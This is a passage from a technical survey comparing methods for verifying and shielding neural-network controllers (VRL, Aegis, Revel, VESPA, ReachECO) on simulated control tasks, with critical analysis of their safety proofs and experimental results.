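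The comparison leaves out the unshielded network, so it does not directly measure how much the shield reduces performance. This hardly matters for most of the systems. The pendulum's shield, for example, intervened about once in every 15 runs, so the network chose nearly all of the actions. But the oscillator's shield intervened about 94 times per run, and the system took an average of 694 steps to settle. If most of the interventions came before it settled, the program may have chosen as many as one in seven of the actions in that period. Zhu and colleagues say that this shield trades performance for safety, but there is no way to tell how much performance is lost without a figure for the network alone.

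Time to a steady state also does not measure how much energy a controller uses or how smoothly it moves, and a user might care about either.

### Why interventions can far outnumber failures

On the quadcopter, the pendulum and the 4-car platoon, the shield intervened about once for each failure of the unshielded network. It intervened 27 times per failure on the 8-car platoon, 38 times on CartPole and 253 times on the oscillator, where it looks far too cautious at first sight.

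Part of the gap may arise because an intervention is a single time step, while one failure may represent a long stretch of bad behaviour. The two counts also come from different runs. As Shi and colleagues explain, an intervention puts the system on a new path, where the network may make mistakes it would not have had the chance to make on the old one.

Zhu and colleagues mostly blame the networks. In the 8-car platoon, they found that the program would correct an unsafe action and the network would choose another at the next step. It took several corrections for the cars to reach a part of the state space that the network could handle. The same thing happens in the scalar example when the network keeps returning 4. The program moves the state slightly back from the edge, and the network immediately pushes it out again.

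According to the 2019 paper, every state in which the platoon's shield intervened was "indeed unsafe". This claim makes sense if it means that the network would have caused a violation from each of those states, in which case all 1,080 interventions were necessary. "Unsafe" can't have the transition system's meaning here, because the shielded platoon never entered a state that was unsafe in that sense.

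For the oscillator, they looked at the unsafe runs of the network alone and judged that 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision. They attribute the roughly 24,000 unnecessary interventions to the large penalty for unsafe states in the search for the program. The penalty affects interventions only indirectly, since the shield never compares the program's action with the network's when it decides whether to intervene. The shield relies on the program's invariant, and if the program behaves very differently from the network, that invariant may leave out harmless states that the network tends to visit. The shield will then block the actions that lead to them.

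The certificate search could have the same effect, because it does not select for large invariants. Zhu and colleagues did not test how many of the 24,000 interventions a larger invariant for the same program would have avoided.

Whether an intervention was necessary also depends on how far ahead one looks. In the scalar example, the blocked first action of 4 would have led to 1.39, a safe state from which the program could easily recover, but the network, left alone, would have reached an unsafe 2.52 two steps later. Zhu and colleagues do not say how long they waited for a violation before they called an intervention ineffective. For CartPole, they also do not give the share of interventions that were effective, although its ratio of interventions to failures was higher than the platoon's.

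For the pendulum with the 30° limit, whose network failed 41 times, the shield intervened 414 times. That is more than six times as often as the shield for the stricter limit, although a looser limit should make shielding easier. The two shields had different programs and invariants, and the networks may have differed too.

### Raising the degree of the invariant

A user of VRL can try to get a more permissive shield by raising the maximum degree of the invariant's polynomial. Every polynomial of degree 4 also fits a template of degree 8, so the best invariant at degree 8 is at least as large as the best at degree 4. Zhu and colleagues tried three degrees on three of their systems, with a two-hour limit for each search.

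| System | Degree | Time to find an invariant | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | over 2 hours | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.82% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving car | 2 | over 2 hours | – | – |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 24.0 s | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| 8-car platoon | 2 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
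| 8-car platoon | 4 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| 8-car platoon | 8 | over 2 hours | – | – |

Wherever two polynomial degrees both worked, the higher one led to fewer interventions, but the size of the reduction and the added overhead varied by system. On the pendulum, going from degree 4 to degree 8 removed about a quarter of the interventions and raised the running-time overhead by only one percentage point. On the self-driving car, it removed 4% of them and nearly quadrupled the overhead. The number of terms helps to explain the difference. The pendulum's two-variable polynomial grows from 15 terms to 45, while the car's four-variable polynomial grows from 70 to 495, and the shield evaluates every term a hundred times per simulated second.

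The time-outs have opposite causes. A polynomial of degree 2 can describe only a few simple shapes, such as ellipses, and perhaps none of them fits between the start states and the unsafe states of the pendulum or the car. Degree 2 was enough for the platoon, even though the platoon has far more variables than the other two systems. At degree 8, the platoon's template is probably too large for the solver. A user therefore can't tell from a time-out whether to raise or lower the degree.

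The intervention counts in the degree 4 rows are far higher than those in the main results, even though Zhu and colleagues used degree 4 for both. The pendulum's shield intervened 65 times in the main experiment and 40,542 times in this one, the self-driving car's 236 and 128,851 times, and the platoon's 1,080 and 37,990 times. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The degree experiments may have used other networks, safety limits or start states, or more runs. Shi and colleagues later re-ran VRL at degree 4 and counted 50 interventions on a pendulum with a 30° limit, which is much closer to the main results.

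The degrees can still be compared despite this discrepancy, as long as the conditions were the same for every row of a given system. But the absolute numbers are hard to use, because the paper's figures for how often a VRL shield interrupts a pendulum's network differ by a factor of more than 600.

### New shields for changed environments

A safety proof applies to one transition system, so a shield loses its guarantee when the dynamics or the set of unsafe states changes. If the pendulum's rod is lengthened, the same push has a different effect, and the old invariant may no longer hold. An obstacle on the road doesn't change how the car moves, but it adds unsafe states, and the old invariant may contain some of them.

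Zhu and colleagues propose keeping the network and building a new shield for the new environment. VRL can do this without access to the network's weights. Shi and colleagues note that this approach may be the only option if the network is an outside supplier's product or too expensive to retrain. The user still needs an updated model of the environment, so someone has to notice the change and measure it.

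Zhu and colleagues trained larger networks, with hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons, so that each would be close to optimal in its original environment. They then changed the environment and ran the old network in it, first alone and then with a new shield.

| Change | Failures without shield | Time to build the shield | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 |
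| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
| Self-driving car: new obstacle | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

The new shields prevented all of these failures, and each shield needed only one branch. Building them took 4 to 10 minutes. Training one of the larger networks took at least 25 minutes, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that building a new shield is substantially faster than training a new network.

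That conclusion depends on which networks one compares. In the main experiment, the networks were smaller and quicker to train, and three of the 15 shields took longer to build than their networks took to train. The pendulum's three-branch shield took 1,107 seconds to build, while its network took 962 seconds to train. Retraining might also take much less than 25 minutes if it continued from the old network in the new environment, but Zhu and colleagues do not report trying this.

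It is also hard to say how much harm the changes did. Zhu and colleagues observe that the network controlling the heavier pendulum failed noticeably more often than the one in their main experiment, with 77 failures compared with 60. But it was also a larger network, and they do not report how often it failed at the pendulum's original weight.

The car's network had never trained with an obstacle, and a new shield does not change the network, so the network kept returning actions that suited an empty road. The car still avoided the obstacle every time because the shield's program took over the steering about 108 times per run, or at more than 2% of all steps.

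## A lighter shield built from one linear rule and a distance threshold

A VRL shield predicts the next state and evaluates a polynomial at every time step, even on systems where it never intervenes. Aegis, a method by Shi and colleagues, instead calculates what a verified linear rule would do in the current state and overrides the network if the network's action is too far from that. In tests, its shields needed less computation and intervened less often, but their guarantee is weaker because the proof covers only the linear rule.

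### A linear model and a first rule

VRL needs equations for the environment. Aegis only needs a simulator, or something else that returns the rate of change $f(s,a)$ for any state and action it is given. It replaces $f$ with a linear model,

$$f(s,a) \approx As + Ba,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constant matrices. Each entry of $A$ measures how strongly one state variable affects the rate of change of another. Aegis estimates these entries by finite differences, which means moving one variable slightly in both directions and comparing the results:

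$$A_{ij} \approx \frac{f_i(s_0 + \epsilon e_j, a_0) - f_i(s_0 - \epsilon e_j, a_0)}{2\epsilon}.$$

Here $s_0$ and $a_0$ are a reference state and action, and $e_j$ changes only the $j$th variable. The entries of $B$ come from changing the action in the same way. In the Duffing oscillator, for example, the spring contributes $-x - x^3$ to the acceleration. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ around $x = 0$, this term is −0.101 at $x = 0.1$ and 0.101 at $x = -0.1$, so the estimated slope is −1.01, compared with a true slope of −1. The cubic term barely affects the estimate, so the linear approximation is accurate near $x = 0$ but badly wrong at $x = 2.5$.

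The first candidate is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the rule that minimizes the total cost

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(s_t^\top Q s_t + a_t^\top R a_t\right).$$

The user chooses $Q$, which sets the cost of being away from the target state, and $R$, which sets the cost of acting. The best rule for a linear model is always linear, $a = -Ks$. If $\tilde A = I + A\,\Delta t$ and $\tilde B = B\,\Delta t$ describe one time step, a solver finds $K$ from two equations:

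$$
\begin{aligned}
K &= (R + \tilde B^\top P \tilde B)^{-1}\tilde B^\top P \tilde A,\\
P &= Q + \tilde A^\top P \tilde A - \tilde A^\top P \tilde B K.
\end{aligned}
$$

The lowest possible cost from a state $s$ is $s^\top P s$, where $P$ is a matrix. The solver starts with a guess for $P$ and applies the equations repeatedly until $P$ stops changing.

For the scalar system $s' = s + 0.1(s + a)$ with $Q = R = 1$, LQR gives a rule of about $a = -2.26s$. Reducing $R$, the penalty on acting, to 0.01 changes the rule to about $a = -7.03s$. Since LQR does not account for unsafe states, Aegis has to check the rule's safety separately.

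### Which start states the rule keeps safe

The check uses a *maximal output admissible set*, the set of all states from which the linear model stays safe forever under a given rule. Control theorists have used these sets since the early 1990s. When the safety limits are linear inequalities, a computer can build the set by adding one time step at a time.

Take a cart with position $x$ and velocity $v$, controlled once per second:

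$$x' = x + v, \qquad v' = v + a.$$

A state is safe if $|x| \le 2$ and $|v| \le 1.5$, and the rule is $a = -0.5x - v$, which makes the next velocity $-0.5x$. The calculation goes as follows:

1. *One step ahead.* The next position is $x + v$. Among safe states it can be as large as 3.5, so the set needs a new condition, $|x + v| \le 2$. The next velocity is at most 1 in size and needs none.
2. *Two steps ahead.* The position will be $0.5x + v$. Among states that meet all the conditions so far, its largest value is 1.75, which is within the limit. The velocity is again at most 1.

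The second round adds no condition, because every state that is safe now and one step later is also safe two steps later. The calculation therefore stops. After one step the cart is again in such a state, so by the same argument it stays safe at every later step. The set consists of the states with $|x| \le 2$, $|v| \le 1.5$ and $|x + v| \le 2$.

Finding the largest value of a linear expression under linear conditions is a *linear program*, which computers solve quickly even with many variables. For some rules, the overall calculation may never stop because each step adds another condition. Aegis then fails to produce a shield, but Shi and colleagues report that this did not happen in their experiments.

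If the set contains every start state, this proves the rule safe on the linear model. Otherwise, the uncovered start states are counterexamples. If the cart may start anywhere with $|x| \le 1$ and $|v| \le 0.8$, the set above covers every start state. The set for the weaker rule $a = -0.1x - 0.5v$ does not, because from $x = 1$ and $v = 0.8$ the cart moves to 1.8 and then to 2.1, which is unsafe.

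Aegis's counterexample is a real failure of the rule on the model, because its set includes every state from which the rule is safe. VRL's counterexamples may instead be states where the rule is safe but VRL could not prove it. However, Aegis can calculate such a set only for a linear model.

To adjust the rule's weights, Aegis then runs the linear model from each counterexample for a fixed number of steps. At each step, it tries slightly larger and slightly smaller weights, and moves the weights towards the version that scores better. The score is mainly the environment's reward, so the method relies on a reward that favours safe states. A badly designed reward could send the search in the wrong direction but could not produce a false proof, because Aegis recalculates the whole set after every round and stops only when no uncovered start state remains.

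The loop ends with one linear rule and no branches. This was enough for all eight systems in the experiments, including CartPole and the 4-car platoon, for which Zhu and colleagues needed four branches each. The two papers use different models and partly different safety limits, but the result fits the evidence from the Duffing oscillator that VRL's extra branches often come from the limits of its proofs.

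### Tuning the threshold

Let $K(s)$ now be the action that the finished rule returns in state $s$, and let $c$ be the network's action. The shield returns

$$
\begin{cases}
K(s) & \text{if } |c - K(s)| > \lambda,\\
c & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the rule controls the machine at every step. At a very large $\lambda$, the network does. Aegis chooses a value in between by simulating the shielded network with different thresholds and minimizing

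$$\log(V + 1) - \frac{V^*}{I + 1},$$

where $V$ is the number of safety violations, $I$ the number of interventions and $V^*$ the number of those interventions that prevented a violation.

The first term is meant to put safety first, but the second term can outweigh a single violation. With natural logarithms, one violation adds 0.69 to the score, while the second term can subtract almost 1. A threshold with no violations and 100 necessary interventions out of 1,000 scores about −0.10. A threshold with one violation and 1,000 interventions, all necessary, scores about −0.31, so Aegis would choose the second threshold. Two violations add about 1.10, which is more than the second term can offset.

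Each score requires many simulated runs, so Aegis uses Bayesian optimization to reduce the number of thresholds it tries. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to the scores measured so far. The model predicts the score at untried thresholds, and Aegis simulates the threshold with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. It repeats these steps a fixed number of times.

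### The pendulum and quadcopter shields

For a pendulum that must stay within 30° and 30° per second, Aegis produced the rule

$$K(\eta,\omega) = -1.913\,\eta + 0.989\,\omega$$

and the threshold $\lambda = 0.220$. At $\eta = 0.1$ and $\omega = 0.1$, the rule returns about −0.09. The shield accepts any action between about −0.31 and 0.13. If the network returns 0.1, that action reaches the machine, but if it returns 0.2, the shield applies −0.09.

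The numbers that Shi and colleagues print for this example do not add up to a safety proof. Their linear model of the pendulum is

$$\dot\eta = 1.9027\,\eta - \omega + c, \qquad \dot\omega = \eta.$$

This is odd, because the angle of a real pendulum changes at the rate $\omega$. With the final rule in control, the first equation becomes roughly $\dot\eta = -0.010\,\eta - 0.011\,\omega$. If the pendulum starts at 20° and 20° per second, its angle barely changes, and its angular velocity passes the limit of 30 after about half a second. The matrix in the example may be meant to give the next state instead of the rate of change. The final rule would then be safe from this starting state, but so would the first LQR rule, which Shi and colleagues report as failing there. The failure counts in their experiments come from simulation, so they do not depend on this example.

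The quadcopter's two state variables, its pitch and yaw angles, must both stay within 90°. The table compares the quadcopter's two shields, with intervention counts over 1,000 runs.

| | VRL | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Work at each step | Predict the next state, then evaluate a degree-4 polynomial with up to 15 terms | Evaluate a linear rule with two terms, then subtract |
| Override if | the polynomial is positive at the predicted state | the two actions differ by more than $\lambda$ |
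| Extra running time | 1.38 s | 0.60 s |
| Extra memory | 1.98 MB | 0.53 MB |
| Interventions | 296 | 232 |
| Time to build | 28 s | 14 s |

Aegis needs no model of the environment once its shield is running, so the shield cannot predict what an action will lead to. It only measures how far the action is from the one the linear rule would give.

Shi and colleagues also tried to make VRL's shields lighter by lowering the polynomial's degree from 4 to 1. They report that the search failed to converge, and for the pendulum no linear certificate exists. The certificate would have to be positive at 30° on both sides, because both states are unsafe. A linear function's value at a midpoint is the average of its values at the endpoints, so the certificate would also be positive at 0°, a start state, where it must not be positive.

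### Results on eight systems

Shi and colleagues tested both methods on eight simulated systems, each with its own trained network. They ran each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps without a shield, and did the same with each kind of shield. They repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

| System | Failures without shield | Extra time (s), VRL / Aegis | Interventions, VRL / Aegis | Time to build (s), VRL / Aegis |
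|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 1.38 / 0.60 | 296 / 232 | 28 / 14 |
| Pendulum, 1 m long | 41 | 2.07 / 0.71 | 50 / 45 | 439 / 85 |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m long | 166 | 2.45 / 1.12 | 211 / 120 | 676 / 254 |
| CartPole, smaller network | 47 | 2.81 / 1.31 | 1,941 / 1,133 | 395 / 118 |
| CartPole, larger network | 96 | 1.93 / 1.48 | 826 / 690 | 503 / 222 |
| Self-driving, 2 m limit | 35 | 2.45 / 1.82 | 147 / 127 | 281 / 43 |
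| Self-driving, 1.5 m limit | 60 | 3.48 / 1.04 | 292 / 139 | 226 / 46 |
| 4-car platoon | 7 | 5.47 / 2.16 | 18 / 17 | 149 / 117 |
| Average | 79 | 2.76 / 1.28 | 473 / 313 | 337 / 112 |

Each shield eliminated all failures on every system. Aegis's shields added less than half as much running time on average as VRL's, and used 0.85 MB of extra memory compared with 3.34 MB. Shi and colleagues do not give the total running times, so it is unclear how much a saving of 1.5 seconds matters in practice.

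Aegis built its shields three times as fast as VRL on average. One reason is that VRL runs the network throughout its search for a program, while Aegis does not run it until it tunes the threshold.

The average gain in permissiveness comes largely from the first CartPole system, which accounts for almost two thirds of the total reduction in interventions. On the shorter pendulum and the platoon, the two methods were nearly level. Aegis also had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike VRL, it tuned $\lambda$ on simulated runs of the same network to avoid unnecessary interventions.

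These experiments also include the network's performance without a shield, which the 2019 paper does not report. On average, the network alone took 13.3 steps to reach a steady state, the network with an Aegis shield took 23.6, and the linear rule alone took 25.1. By this measure, the shield removed most of the network's advantage over the rule.

The slowdown is hard to reconcile with the intervention counts. An average of 313 interventions in 1,000 runs means that most runs had none, and the shield cannot slow a run in which it never intervenes. If both figures describe the same kind of run, the runs with interventions must have taken an average of more than 30 extra steps to settle. Shi and colleagues accept the slowdown in exchange for safety but do not explain how so few interventions could cause it.

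### A verified rule in an unverified shield

Shi and colleagues write that their shields prevent violations "at all times", but they prove this only for the linear rule on the linear model. A shielded machine follows a mixture of the rule's actions and the network's, and the maximal output admissible set does not cover this mixture.

The scalar system shows how this shield can fail. A state is unsafe if $|s| \ge 2$, and the rule $a = -3s$ is safe because it gives $s' = 0.8s$. Suppose the network always returns an action 5 higher than the rule's, and the threshold is 6. The difference is always below the threshold, so the shield never intervenes. The next state is $0.8s + 0.5$, so a run that starts at 1 passes through 1.3, 1.54, 1.73 and 1.89 and becomes unsafe at 2.01.

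VRL rules this out by testing the predicted next state against its invariant. Aegis could do something similar with little computation. A maximal output admissible set that covers every start state is an inductive invariant for the rule, and checking whether a state is in the set takes only a few linear inequalities (six for the cart). If the shield applied this check to the predicted next state, the whole system could be proved safe, at least on the linear model. Aegis instead uses the set only to verify the rule and does not check it at run time.

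An ablation study, which measures the effect of removing parts of a method, shows how much Aegis depends on its threshold. Shi and colleagues built one version that kept the first LQR rule without refining it, and another that kept the refined rule but drew the threshold at random. The table gives averages over the eight systems.

| Version | Failures per 1,000 runs | Interventions | Extra time |
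|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 79 | – | – |
| Aegis | 0 | 313 | 1.28 s |
| LQR rule, tuned threshold | 43 | 390 | 2.10 s |
| Verified rule, random threshold | 117 | 642 | 3.99 s |

Refining the rule matters, since failures rose from 0 to 43 without refinement. But the version with a random threshold failed more often than the unshielded networks, even though its linear rule had passed verification.

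Shi and colleagues explain that a random threshold can be too high, which lets unsafe actions through, or too low, which causes needless interventions. Neither problem explains why the shield increased failures. If the threshold were so high that the shield never intervened, the failure rate would stay at the network's 79, and if it were so low that the rule always acted, the rate would be close to zero. The extra failures must therefore come from mixing the network's actions with the rule's.

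A shield can cause a failure by moving the system to a state that the network would have avoided. In the scalar system, suppose the network without a shield would stay safe by returning −11 at $s = 1$, which brings the state to 0, and then keeping it there. With a threshold of 6, the shield blocks −11 because it is 8 away from the rule's −3. It applies −3 instead, and the state moves to 0.8. If the network returns an action 5 above the rule's at every step from then on, the shield accepts each one, and the system becomes unsafe six steps later.

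### Choosing a threshold by proof

Control theory offers a way to choose $\lambda$ that would close the gap. Whatever the network does, the action that reaches the machine is never more than $\lambda$ away from the rule's. The network's influence is therefore equivalent to a disturbance $d$ of limited size, and the scalar system becomes

$$s' = 0.8s + 0.1d, \qquad |d| \le \lambda.$$

If $\lambda \le 4$ and $|s| < 2$, then $|s'| < 1.6 + 0.4 = 2$. So any threshold up to 4 keeps this system safe with any network, and no simulation is needed to show it.

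For systems with more variables, *Theory and computation of disturbance invariant sets for discrete-time linear systems* (Kolmanovsky and Gilbert, 1998) gives algorithms for finding the largest set that a linear system never leaves under any disturbance of limited size. If that set contained all the start states for a given $\lambda$, this would prove the whole shield safe on the linear model. Aegis does not include this check, so nobody knows whether the pendulum's threshold of 0.22 would pass it.

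A provable threshold might be too small to be useful, because it has to allow for the worst possible network. It would still not depend on the state. For example, in the scalar system with $\lambda = 4$, the shield blocks an action of 5 at $s = 0$, although the next state would be a harmless 0.5.

The limit on the network's actions can instead vary with the state. For each state, the method in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) calculates a set of actions that satisfy a stability condition even under the worst disturbance in its model. It then replaces the network's action with the nearest one in that set. Every action the machine receives satisfies the condition, so the combined controller keeps the stability guarantee of the linear controller it is built on.

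Another approach is to prove that the network stays close enough to a safe controller. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts with a controller that plans several steps ahead and is designed to stay safe even if its actions are off by a set amount. The paper gives conditions that guarantee a neural copy's actions stay within that amount of the original's, so the copy can replace the controller without losing the safety guarantee. In both methods, the permitted difference comes from a proof, whereas Aegis finds it by trial.

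### How much 1,000 safe runs show

There is no proof for the mixture, so the evidence that an Aegis shield works is that no test run failed. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in 1,000 independent runs is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.3% per run.

That is a large improvement for the quadcopter, whose network failed in 18.2% of runs. The 4-car platoon's network failed in only 0.7% of runs, so the same result shows only that the shield removes more than about half of the failures. The ten repetitions strengthen the evidence, because an average of zero means that none of them had a failure, and 10,000 safe runs would put the limit at about 0.03%. If Shi and colleagues built a new shield for each repetition, this limit applies to the average failure rate of the ten shields.

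Both limits apply only to start states sampled at random as in the tests, with the same network and simulator. They provide little information about a small group of start states that random sampling rarely reaches, where a proof would help most.

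## Using counterexamples to retrain or repair the controller itself

When a proof fails, VRL and Aegis change the shield and leave the neural policy as it is, so the network keeps returning the same bad actions. An engineer who can change the controller can instead use the counterexample to correct it, then try to verify it again. A controller that passes can run without a shield.

### Revel: training the network and the shield together

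*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces Revel, a method that keeps the shield but rebuilds it several times while the network is still learning. Revel is meant to make training itself safe, because a robot that learns by trial and error can do damage long before training ends.

A Revel policy consists of a neural policy $f$, a simpler shield $g$ and an inductive invariant $\varphi$ that proves $g$ safe. In state $s$ it returns

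$$
h(s) =
\begin{cases}
f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s, f(s)) \subseteq \varphi,\\
g(s) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $P^{\#}(s,a)$ is the set of next states that a worst-case model allows. The rule is VRL's run-time switch, except that it checks every state a disturbance could lead to instead of a single predicted state.

Training starts with a shield that a person has written and a verifier has proved safe. Revel then repeats three steps:

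1. *Lift.* Train a network to imitate the current shield, and use it as $f$.
2. *Update.* Improve $f$ by reinforcement learning, while $g$ and $\varphi$ stay fixed and keep the system safe.
3. *Project.* Fit a new shield to the improved policy and prove the new shield safe.

As in VRL, the safety proof uses only $g$ and $\varphi$, so Revel never has to verify a neural network. Verifying one would have been impractical, since the best tools of the time failed to verify any of the networks in these experiments within half an hour.

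Revel uses counterexamples in its projection step. The new shield divides the state space into regions and uses a linear rule in each. To refine it, Revel cuts a region in two and fits a separate rule to each half by gradient descent. Before each gradient step, it draws a box around the current weights, larger than the step, and searches the box for unsafe rules. It trims these from the box until it can prove that every remaining rule is safe. If the gradient step ends outside the box, Revel moves the weights back to the nearest point inside.

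In the scalar system $s' = s + 0.1(s + a)$ with the rule $a = \theta s$, the next state is $(1.1 + 0.1\theta)s$, so the rule is safe for any $\theta$ from −21 to −1. Suppose $\theta$ is currently −1.5 and the box of allowed $\theta$ values runs from −2.5 to −0.5. At $\theta = -0.5$ the state grows by 5% per step, so Revel has to trim the box, at best to the range from −2.5 to −1. If closer imitation of the network would move $\theta$ to −0.8, Revel stops it at −1. The counterexample is an unsafe controller that rules out part of the search space, as in classical CEGIS.

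Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten simulated tasks, including driving, avoiding obstacles and following another car, and built five new shields during each training run. Revel's policies outperformed those trained the same way with a fixed shield on four of the tasks, by a wide margin on two. On one obstacle task, the robot with the fixed shield turned sharply where the shield intervened, while Revel's robot took a smooth path. Two standard learning methods, DDPG and CPO, each broke the safety rules during training on eight of the ten tasks, although CPO is designed to limit such violations.

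Building the shields takes a lot of computation, on average 87% of the training time on eight of the tasks. The finished policy still needs its shield, and the guarantee in these experiments covers only a fixed number of steps. The guarantee also depends on a worst-case model that Anderson and colleagues built by hand and did not update during training.

### Training on the verifier's own error

*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification* (2022) introduced Marvel, which trains a program until a verifier accepts it, instead of using a shield. *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) describes what appears to be the same method under the name VEL.

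They start from a problem with counterexamples that are paths to an unsafe state. A verifier tracks a nonlinear system by enclosing its reachable states in simple shapes. These shapes are slightly too large, and the excess grows with each step. The path may therefore run through states that the real system never reaches, in which case no amount of training in a simulator would remove it.

VEL trains on the enclosures instead. It measures how far the worst point in any enclosure violates the specification, then adjusts the program's parameters by random search to reduce that distance. If a pendulum must stay within 90° and the worst enclosure extends to 97°, the error is 7°. An error of zero proves that the program meets the specification. VEL produced verified programs for all 14 of its benchmarks, though seven of them needed no correction. Wang and Zhu acknowledge that the search can converge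 to an error above zero.

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into cells and tells the network only which cell the system is in, so the controller takes the same action throughout a cell. If the proof fails in some cell, Trainify splits that cell so the controller can distinguish between its parts, then trains again on the finer grid. Some splits respond to false alarms, which Jin and colleagues accept so that they don't have to check whether each counterexample is real. All of their controllers for six control tasks eventually passed verification.

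### VESPA: practising where the proof fails

In November 2026, König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, proposed using a failed proof to decide where a controller should practise. Their controllers are decision trees that test one variable at a time, for example whether the pole's angle is below some number. Such tests cut the state space into boxes with one action in each, and this simplifies verification:

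1. Start with a box that contains all the start states.
2. Cut it along the tree's boundaries, so that all the states in a piece receive the same action.
3. Move each piece forward by one time step and enclose the result in a new box.
4. If any box reaches the unsafe region, stop. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.

The new boxes can be slightly too large, so the check may raise a false alarm, but passing it is still a proof. For systems whose variables are closely linked, such as a car's position and speed, VESPA can use zonotopes, symmetric shapes that may have slanted sides. Zonotopes follow linear motion exactly but fit less well after a cut.

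VESPA records the actions that led to each unsafe box and traces them backwards to an earlier region, ten steps back for CartPole, because the pole has already fallen in the unsafe box and training from there would be pointless. It then retrains the tree by reinforcement learning, starting half of the runs in these earlier regions and half in the usual start states, so that the tree can still handle ordinary runs. For CartPole, it keeps the new tree only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps as the old one.

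CartPole also shows why a high reward is no substitute for a proof. The environment gives a reward for each step until the pole falls too far or the cart leaves the track, so the reward measures the same property that a safety proof would establish. König and colleagues tried to prove that six tree policies with near-maximal rewards were safe for 200 steps. All six attempts failed, and the proof for one policy reached only 27 steps. That policy may still be safe at step 28, but at least two of the six fail before step 200. For one of these two, only 12 of 100 million sampled start states led to a failure, so a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly have missed it. All six policies were proved safe for ten steps, the same length as Bastani and colleagues' 2018 CartPole proof.

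To test how much the counterexamples help, König and colleagues ran the same loop without them. In this baseline, they still verified every new tree and decided whether to keep it, but they began all training runs in the usual start states. In the second task, MountainCarContinuous, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. "Safe" has the unusual meaning here that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every start position.

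| | Before retraining | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: verified steps after two rounds | 63.8 | at least 85.1 | at least 74.5 |
| CartPole: verified steps at the end | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: average reward at the end | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCarContinuous: fully verified runs | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCarContinuous: average reward at the end | 84 | 92 | 92 |

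On CartPole, two rounds with counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds without them, though no tree passed verification for all 200 steps. The final gap is harder to judge because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of the 48 without, so the table gives lower bounds. The early rounds are better evidence. After three rounds, the tree trained with counterexamples had the longer proof in 26 of 48 matched pairs and the shorter one in five.

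The longer CartPole proofs came with lower reward. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training runs ended after 200 steps, while reward accrues for up to 500. But both loops had the same limit, so that limit alone does not explain why reward fell nearly four times as much with counterexamples.

Some of the gain in verified steps may also come from the trees being easier to verify rather than safer. In 21 cases, König and colleagues split the part of the start region that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of the 21 cases, the proof then continued past the original point of failure for every smaller box, so it had failed at least partly because the original boxes were too large.

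False alarms hardly matter on MountainCarContinuous, where 98.6% of the regions without a proof contained a real failure. VESPA traces each failure back to the start in this task, so its counterexamples are start positions without a proof, as in VRL. But the comparison with the baseline is less decisive. Both loops produced a fully verified policy in 42 of the 60 matched pairs, while only the loop with counterexamples succeeded in 11 and only the baseline in four. If counterexamples made no difference and the pairs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The pairs were not independent, since all the runs started from six distinct policies, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Much of the improvement seems to come from repeatedly retraining and verifying, regardless of where the training runs begin.

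### ReachECO: finding an earlier action to change

Retraining can alter a controller's behaviour everywhere, so correcting one failure may cause another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this with ReachECO, a method for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. ReachECO changes the action only in selected cells. The controllers in the paper's tests learn by gradient descent, as neural networks do, but they compile into logic circuits, and each repair adds a small circuit.

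The difficulty is finding the right cell. In the car-following task, a controller acts every 0.1 seconds and can slow the car relative to the one ahead at up to 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. At a closing speed of 40 m/s, the car needs 8 metres to match the other car's speed. Suppose the gap is 10 metres and the controller does nothing.

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Can full braking still prevent a crash? |
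|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 10 m | 40 m/s | Yes, with 2 m to spare |
| 0.1 s | 6 m | 40 m/s | No |
| 0.2 s | 2 m | 40 m/s | No |

The crash happens just after the third decision, but a shield would have to change the first decision to prevent it. Blocking the second would already be too late, even though no collision occurs within that time step.

ReachECO finds such decisions by searching backwards:

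1. Compute boxes of reachable states step by step, as VESPA does, until the action in some box might be unsafe.
2. Look for another action that keeps every state in that box safe for one step.
3. If there is none, go back to the previous box and look for an action from which the controller can stay safe for two steps, whichever box the system enters next. Keep going back and adding a step until the search succeeds or fails at the start.
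4. Combine the changes. Two failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one choice per cell that satisfies every requirement. If none exists, search further back.
5. Verify again from the earliest step that the changes affect.

During the search, ReachECO also records regions from which no available action prevents a later violation. It then treats these regions as unsafe, which reveals problems earlier. In a smaller version of the car-following task, this cut the average time for verification and repair from 163 seconds to 29.

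### What the three theorems assume

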